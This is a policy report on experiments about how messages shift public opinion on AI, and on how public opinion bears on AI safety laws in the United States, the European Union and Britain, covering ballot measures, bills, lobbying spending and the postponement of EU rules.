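Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group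 read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The results for immediate harms were mixed:

- Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. A smaller rise in the third was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.
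- Ratings of how serious they would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. They did not fall in the third.

The only sign of distraction is the drop in the second experiment, which did not replicate. Participants in the third experiment also thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate ones, though about as serious if they happened. This fits the simpler explanation for why extinction messages do badly. But those ratings are from 2024, and most Americans now report some concern about human survival, so a message test might have different results today.

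Rating scales are a weak test of distraction because a person can give every danger a high score, whereas newspapers have limited space and governments have limited money. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would make people choose. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment scheduled for August to November 2026, asks participants to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI.

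Frightening images may add little to the effect of frightening text. In a 2021 experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Images of menacing film robots made no difference to support for AI.

### A politician's speech

The largest experiment on political messages measured demand for government action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most of them read a statement by an invented politician. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI, while the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. In the control group,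 which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

The table shows how far each statement moved people from the control group's answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

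A majority wanted intervention whichever speech they read, from about 61% after the optimistic one to about 71% after the pessimistic one. But "intervene" is a broad word that can include subsidizing AI. On specific policies, all three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution and for constraints on big technology companies. The speeches shifted people's general views in the expected direction but didn't give them a clear idea of what to do.

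Most experiments show people only one side of an argument, unlike a real campaign. The balanced statement partly addresses this by including both optimistic and pessimistic arguments. It raised demand for intervention by about 40% less than the pessimistic statement did, so the optimistic arguments seem to have weakened the pessimistic ones without cancelling them. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) also included competing messages, but about AI image generators, where the dispute is mainly over art.

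Battiston and colleagues also checked whether people who said they would sign a petition did so. Participants could choose one of three petitions and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample did, or one in 14 of those who had said they would. Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the petition effects in the table are effects on intentions. Trippenbach and colleagues' test recorded no actions, so the same caution applies to it.

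### Forecasts and facts about jobs

If people demand little because they think AI's effects are far off, an early forecast should alarm them. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024, in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups each read a different expert forecast of when AI would be able to replace workers in many professions (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group read no forecast.

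The date given in the forecast had little effect. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because it seemed the most believable. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies hardly changed. This result could already be out of date, because a forecast that people dismissed in early 2024 may be more convincing after two more years of progress in AI.

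Information can also reassure people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on the likely effects of automation on employment, and participants became less concerned. The first version of that paper dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT. The effects on demand for policy ran in opposite directions depending on what people had believed beforehand, and such effects can cancel out in an average. If a fact sheet raised support for government help by 6 points in half of a sample and lowered it by 6 points in the other half, the average effect would be zero.

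### Parties, presidents and scientists

A clean party-cue experiment would describe the same AI rule to everyone, tell a random half that Republican leaders support it and the other half that Democratic leaders do, and then compare the answers of each party's voters. Such experiments on AI policy are very hard to find.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. They described a candidate for the 2026 elections, with the party and one position on AI chosen at random, and asked whether the position made respondents more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal preemption (a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI).

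| Candidate's position | Democratic-aligned voters | Republican-aligned voters |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harm to children | More likely to support | More likely to support |
| Limit state regulation of AI | Less likely to support | Roughly neutral nationally, but much less likely in the most Republican states |
| Speed up permits for data centres' power supply | Less likely to support | Roughly neutral nationally |

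In the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican candidates who favored limiting state regulation lost support among voters of both parties. In other states, they did not. This difference needs to be tested in a larger study, because dividing the sample by candidate's party, position, type of state and voter's own party leaves an average of only about 170 people in each combination.

The experiment also measures how a position changes people's view of a candidate, whereas a party-cue test would measure how a party changes people's view of a position. Toscano and Stone themselves advise caution because respondents had to guess how they would react.

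The same survey asked respondents for their reactions to quotations about AI from public figures, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with a call by Pope Leo XIV for developers to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with a warning by the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32% with praise of AI by the investor Marc Andreessen. The survey could have measured how much knowing the speaker affects agreement if it had shown the names to a random half of respondents.

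Experiments on other subjects suggest that party cues could matter. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on an invented free trade agreement. Support fell significantly among people who learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it. Politics can also affect how people respond to an AI system. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which ChatGPT became less persuasive when participants had reason to think it was politically biased.

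*How new issues become polarized* describes broad bipartisan support among state legislators in the early years of AI policy, when neither party had an established position. Party cues have since become clearer, but only to Democrats. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 10% were unsure. Among Republicans, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure, although 77% approved of his presidency overall.

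Many Republicans evidently don't know Trump's position or don't know what to think of it. In the same poll, 73% of them put safety ahead of innovation in AI, while 42% thought Trump put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. If he campaigned loudly against an AI safety law, Republican support for it could fall much further than polls have shown. This is a guess based on other issues, but *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily survey, provides slight evidence for it. Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump's election.

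Political scientists disagree about whether politicians have much to gain from a fight over AI. Battiston and colleagues think they don't, because the speeches in their experiment moved opinion towards the middle and persuaded nobody new to sign a petition. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about who will win and lose from AI already followed party lines. Dolan says politicians could exploit this divide. Battiston and colleagues can't rule that out, because their experiment did not vary the politician's party.

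Attributing a message to a scientist rather than a journalist seems to make little difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. The messenger mattered for only one of many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both messages drew on the authority of science. Using a technology executive or a trade union as the messenger might have produced a larger difference.

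The message's content mattered more, at least for beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points. It raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant in the usual two-sided test.

### Who moves, and for how long

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the effects of the speeches varied with people's prior beliefs. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised fears of job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology, knowledge of AI, general risk aversion or country.

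This looks like the opposite of Kahan and colleagues' nanotechnology experiment, in which the same information increased disagreement between cultural groups. The yes-or-no question may partly explain the difference. A pessimist who already wants intervention can't express stronger support after a gloomy speech, but an optimist can still switch to yes. Some groups, however, did divide further after reading a statement, including people over 65 and those in jobs highly exposed to AI.

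Almost no studies have tested whether personality predicts who changes their mind. Gender may affect how people respond to some messages, since women's support for a company's use of AI fell faster than men's as job gains became less certain.

Very few of these researchers checked whether the effects lasted. Battiston and colleagues re-interviewed 2,991 participants about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference was about ±5 points, so the follow-up could have missed an effect that had shrunk by half. The American election and the fall of the German government had also given people many other things to think about.

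The original effects may also have been unusually large because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and few voters study a speech that closely. On the other hand, a real campaign repeats its message for months, and real party leaders, unlike invented politicians, have supporters who want to agree with them. The Danish voters who followed their parties on welfare cuts, for example, were responding to leaders they had already chosen.

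## Public opinion and AI safety law in the United States

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot, but hardly anyone named AI as the main reason for their vote. Three states have passed safety laws for the most capable AI systems, and Congress has passed none. Salience, agreement between the parties, organised support and obstacles to repeal all help a law survive. AI safety law has little salience, and it is less clear how well it meets the other conditions.

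### How much AI affected the elections

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). An issue that drives so few votes can decide only very close races. If that 1% would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates but all chose the same one because of AI, the margin would move by one percentage point.

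Voters had more pressing worries in other polls too. Economic issues came first in NBC's exit polls, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026). The economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in a pre-election AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This is compatible with Cygnal's finding, because a voter can consider several issues major but only one the most important. Data centres and AI are also different subjects. A voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill might call it a major factor and still tell Cygnal that she voted on the cost of living.

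Neither question shows whether AI changed anyone's vote. CBS News concludes that opposition to data centres helped Democrats, since most opponents voted Democratic. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress that day (Quarshie, 2026, *Shifting demographics helped Democrats win big*), so most members of many large groups would have voted for them anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

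Cygnal also asked which industries the victorious Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians therefore have public permission to regulate AI, but can't expect many votes for doing it. They also risk few votes by quietly weakening a law later, and Culpepper expects business lobbies to win under those conditions.

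### Forty-one votes on data centres

Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have applied to other developments. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters overall voted against data centres.

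The data centre votes are weak evidence of support for AI safety rules, because voters had other reasons to object. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, noise and land use. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. A town that bans a data centre gains no control over how a company tests its AI, and the company can train the same system elsewhere. Even someone who fears human extinction might oppose a ban because they want the tax revenue, and a heavy chatbot user could reasonably support one.

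Opposition to data centres can also grow without people becoming gloomier about AI, as it did in Annenberg's panel.

The towns that voted were not typical. Ohio and Illinois had two-thirds of the measures, with 21 and seven respectively. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which tend to appear where opponents are already organised. But opposition is also common outside those towns. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

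Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the data centres. Cygnal's focus groups offer some support for this. Participants called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Explaining that the same buildings run GPS and Netflix persuaded few of them. A better test would compare these votes with votes on warehouses or factories that use as much land, water and power. If AI itself is part of the objection, data centres should get less support.

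The results still matter to politicians, because Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. Several successful candidates had campaigned on the issue. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a tax exemption for data centres and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). These promises are about money and land, and a politician could keep all of them without ever voting for a safety test.

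The agreement between the parties might not last. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans highly concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase. If people come to see opposition to data centres as an environmental cause, Republicans may become less opposed to them.

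### State laws and the proposals in Congress

The state laws apply to developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). The trade publication The Paypers describes the California and New York laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the best guide to the federal bills. The table shows who backs each.

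| Measure | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 | Sponsors and signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Democratic sponsor and governor |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 | Democratic sponsors and governor |
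| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Democratic governor |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Independent audits, incident reports, uniform national standards | Not enacted | Obernolte (Republican), with cosponsors from both parties |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not enacted | Trahan (Democrat) |
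| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | Not enacted | Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability for harm to third parties | Discussion draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

The three current federal proposals (the last three rows) would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. SAFE goes furthest, because it would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI systems gain new capabilities, and would require human oversight of AI that does AI research.

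All three state laws come from states that Democrats govern, but Democratic control didn't guarantee a strict law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 the next year.

### The fight over federal override

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws. AI companies mostly favour a single national set of rules, since complying with fifty different ones would be expensive. Safety groups fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with weak federal ones.

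Federal attempts to override state AI laws have failed so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't overturn a state law on its own.

In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

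None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may be holding back because the bill no longer overrides state laws, but this is a guess, since the bill changed in other ways too. If it is right, the two parties could agree on what safety rules should require and still fail to pass any because they disagree over whether to override state laws.

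Republicans also disagree among themselves about federal override of state AI laws. Nearly all Republican senators voted against it in 2025, and in Toscano and Stone's experiment, Republican candidates lost votes in the most Republican states for supporting limits on state regulation.

### Is AI safety still a cross-party issue?

Voters do not clearly favor either party on AI. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March. Asked which party handled AI better, 20% said the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, while 33% said neither was good at it and 24% saw no difference. The parties' shares were lower than on any other issue in the survey. The Republican pollster Bill McInturff called the issue "up for grabs".

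The parties differed more in their feelings about AI. Among Republicans, 33% were positive and 33% negative, compared with 20% and 56% of Democrats. Axios reports that 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Even so, Republicans and Democrats have supported mandatory testing about equally.

Republicans and Democrats have worked together on AI, but mostly in small numbers. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Of the three current proposals, only SAFE has backers from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican.

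The Trump administration's conduct may be the strongest evidence that Republicans can support safety rules. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval process would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SI Force, a White House body, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A year earlier, the president was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

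Many Republicans are still unsure about Trump's AI policy, so they could follow him if he publicly embraced safety rules. But if those rules rested only on his administration's policy, the next president could drop them without asking Congress.

### Money for and against regulation

AI companies, their executives and their investors have given over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs have spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

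The AI industry is split between two networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes Leading the Future's strategy as punishing lawmakers who push for state rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

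Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Stan's figures for Bores are slightly higher, with $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First supporting him.

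Bores lost despite having the bigger spender on his side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat an opponent without gaining an ally. Its spending might still have been worthwhile if it made other legislators afraid to sponsor AI laws, but there is little sign of that so far. Illinois enacted its audit law the month after Bores's defeat, and the three federal proposals are stricter than what came before.

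The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate the data centre boom. They may also have wanted the gratitude of candidates who were certain to win. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

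These defeats don't show that AI money backfires. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that crypto and AI super PACs spent a combined $250 million and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. But about $170 million of the total came from the crypto industry, and the three losing candidates it spent the most on in November were all Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost both chambers. Measuring the effect of AI money would require comparing similar candidates who did and didn't receive it.

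A company's support for regulation can also have limits. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. A law whose main organised defender is an AI company would be vulnerable if that company's interests changed.

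Other supporters have less money but are more politically diverse. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders, asking them to require binding standards and independent audits and not to override stronger state laws. The signatories include Consumer Reports, the progressive group Demand Progress Action and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

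Safety laws could also create groups that defend them. Once Illinois requires annual audits, the auditing firms will have a financial reason to oppose repeal. FRONTIER and MONITOR might do the same nationally, because both rely on independent organisations to evaluate AI. SAFE gives that work to government employees, which may make it the strictest of the three but leave it with fewer private defenders. However, firms paid by AI companies may be less willing to fail their models, so private evaluation may make a law harder to repeal but is not necessarily safer.

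### How hard the laws would be to repeal

California, New York and Illinois could each repeal their AI safety law with ordinary legislative majorities and a governor's signature. Repeal seems unlikely while Democrats run all three states, and federal override is the greater danger to the laws. Companies have more reason to seek an override as more states pass strict laws.

A federal AI safety law would be difficult to pass. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Any AI safety law before 2029 will almost certainly need Republican support.

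The same obstacles would protect the law once it passed, because a future majority would also need 60 votes in the Senate and a willing president to repeal it.

But a government can weaken a law without repealing it. All three proposals put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at any time. An unsympathetic secretary could appoint lenient officials, set weak standards or never use the power to block a model. Few voters would notice, because there would be no repeal for the press to report.

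Timing makes this worse for SAFE because most of its measures would begin only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. That president could decide how strict the rules were before anyone was used to them.

### Two scenarios

In one scenario, the parties continue to move apart and AI safety law depends on who governs. Democrats pass strict laws in the states they control, while Republicans try to override them and relax federal rules whenever they hold the presidency. Some evidence supports this scenario. The party gap in worry about AI is larger in YouGov's recent polls, Democrats signed all three state laws, and the FRONTIER Act lost Obernolte. Trust in the government as a regulator has already switched sides with the presidency, so supporters of the party out of power might stop defending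 a regulator whose rules they once wanted.

In the other scenario, concern in both parties protects the law. Republicans may worry less than Democrats about AI in general, but large majorities of both want government testing, and both voted against data centres. The 99-to-1 vote on override, Hawley's bill and the Trump administration's requirements show that Republican politicians can support restrictions. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028.

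The second scenario seems more likely for the text of a federal law, because Congress can hardly pass one without votes from both parties. The first seems more likely for enforcement. A bipartisan law could remain law for decades but be strictly enforced only under presidents who wanted that.

A vote in Congress would be the clearest early test of whether AI safety law will become a partisan issue. If a third of Republicans voted for a safety law, later Republican leaders would find it awkward to campaign against it, but a law that passed with two or three Republican votes would be easy to portray as a Democratic one. Another test would be whether a state with a Republican governor and legislature passes a frontier safety law like those in California, New York and Illinois, since its sponsors could not be following Democratic leaders.

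Polls could show whether Trump's decision to sign or veto a bill changed opinion if pollsters asked the same people about the same rules before and after. In 2025, 84% of Republicans supported mandatory government testing for AI that makes important decisions. Danish parties moved their voters' opinions on welfare by about 15 points. If a veto moved Republicans as much, 69% would still support testing. Republican politicians could probably oppose the law without losing many votes, as long as only 1% of people chose candidates based on AI. Pollsters should ask whether people want to repeal the law, because demand for further regulation could fall simply because the law had satisfied it.

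## Public opinion and AI safety law in Europe and Asia

South Korea has a dedicated AI law although its people are among the least concerned about AI, while Britain, where people are among the more anxious, has none. The European Union's law is far more detailed than South Korea's, but in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the main duties days before they were due to begin. Public concern alone is evidently a poor guide to how much AI law a place has or how firmly it will stick to that law.

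### The European Union postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Some of the most demanding apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, keep records and make sure a person can oversee how the systems work. Most of these requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

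An amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect six days before that deadline. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, machinery and toys.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the wording.

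The amendment did not delay the rules closest to the American frontier safety laws. Developers of general-purpose AI models must still meet transparency and reporting duties, and the largest models carry extra duties on systemic risk. The amendment also strengthened the European AI Office, which enforces these rules, by letting it carry out inspections and impose penalties for continuing infringements of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year could pay up to €5 million a day.

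Europeans differ considerably in how they feel about AI. About half of Italians and Greeks were mainly concerned in 2025, while 37% of Spaniards had a favourable view and 20% an unfavourable one. Europeans agree more about regulation. English, Posthofen and colleagues at the polling company YouGov asked people in late 2025 to choose between effective regulation, even if it slows AI down, and free development with less regulation. Respondents preferred effective regulation by 73% to 16% in Spain, 59% to 19% in Germany and 55% to 20% in Romania.

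Neither that support nor the number of bodies that had to agree prevented the delay. Only the European Commission can propose a change to the Act, which then needs a majority in the European Parliament and the backing of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and it was law about eight months later. Tsebelis would expect so many veto players to slow change, but they do so only if some of them want to keep the law as it is.

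### Did outrage succeed where concern failed?

In the amendment, diffuse concern may have lost to organised companies, while outrage over a specific harm succeeded. The people protected by the duties for high-risk AI systems may never learn that an algorithm rejected their job application, whereas it is easy to picture a schoolgirl finding a fake nude of herself online. A scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's xAI, broke out during the negotiations, after the Commission had published its proposal.

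AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the EU exempted machinery from having to comply with both the AI Act and separate machinery rules after lobbying by Siemens, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. This is a single secondary account, and it concerns the exemption, not the postponement. As an elected politician, Merz may have been speaking for German voters, but if so, his position was closer to that of the 19% than the 59%.

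The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to late technical standards and official guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Companies can hardly prove that they meet unfinished standards. This explanation and the one about lobbying can both be true, since companies that want a delay will naturally point to missing standards, and some of them help to write those standards.

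Companies also didn't get every concession the Commission proposed. One would have let developers who judged their own systems not to be high-risk skip registering them in certain cases. According to the law firm Freshfields, that proposal was dropped in the negotiations, and the developers must still register, with less paperwork. Few voters probably felt strongly about a registration database, so whoever defended the requirement in the negotiations probably did so without much public pressure.

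The ban is weak evidence that outrage can overcome organised interests, because few organised interests opposed it. No large European manufacturer depends on nudification apps. Stronger evidence would be a scandal that led the EU to impose a costly rule on big companies over their objections, such as strict testing of all AI medical devices after one made a fatal error.

The amendment shows that a duty is easy to postpone before it takes effect. Nobody lost a protection they had already used, and probably few people knew the original date. The duties also had few organised defenders, though companies that prepared on time may resist a second postponement. Late 2027 will be a better test of the high-risk rules than 2026 was.

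### Britain: anxious, but without a law

In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said AI products made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. Only 29% were excited by them, down 8 points from 2025. In the YouGov survey by English and colleagues, 78% of Britons preferred regulation and 8% preferred free development, the widest margin reported for any country.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". The day after she did so, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a poll showing that the public wanted an independent regulator (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). In that poll of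 1,928 adults, 89% agreed that AI products should be proved safe before release even if this slows things down. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements that invite agreement, so YouGov's 78% is the better figure.

Ministers were still resisting a bill in the autumn of 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer consulted for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law, since a developer who copies without permission usually risks being sued, not prosecuted. Speaking for the government in September, Lord Wood of Anfield said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

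Then the tone changed. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and that humans must always keep control of it. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
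- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, and he did not promise a law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for its own AI bill.

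Public opinion doesn't seem to have caused the change, since Britons had favoured regulation by large margins for at least a year before Burnham acted in November. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), conversations with AI companies and talks with other leaders. He also said that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had been reported that month than in the previous six months combined. Politicians may prefer to say that they follow expert advice rather than polls, but the timing fits his account.

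Low salience helps explain why ministers could ignore such large majorities. In June 2026, adults most often named the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%) as important issues facing the country, according to the ONS, Britain's statistics office. Concern about AI also looks weaker when people have to choose among threats. In one YouGov poll, 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Yet when English and colleagues' survey let people in nine countries, including Britain, pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, an average of 13% picked AI, compared with 14% for the bees dying out and 61% for nuclear war. These results are compatible, since people can be concerned about AI and still consider three other threats more likely. That survey dates from the summer of 2025, however, before the incidents that put AI in the news in 2026.

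Britain has no frontier AI law to repeal. The weak point is AISI, which depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that this cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, and finds ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any power to stop a deployment. A company could legally withhold a model from AISI, and a future government could shrink the institute without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

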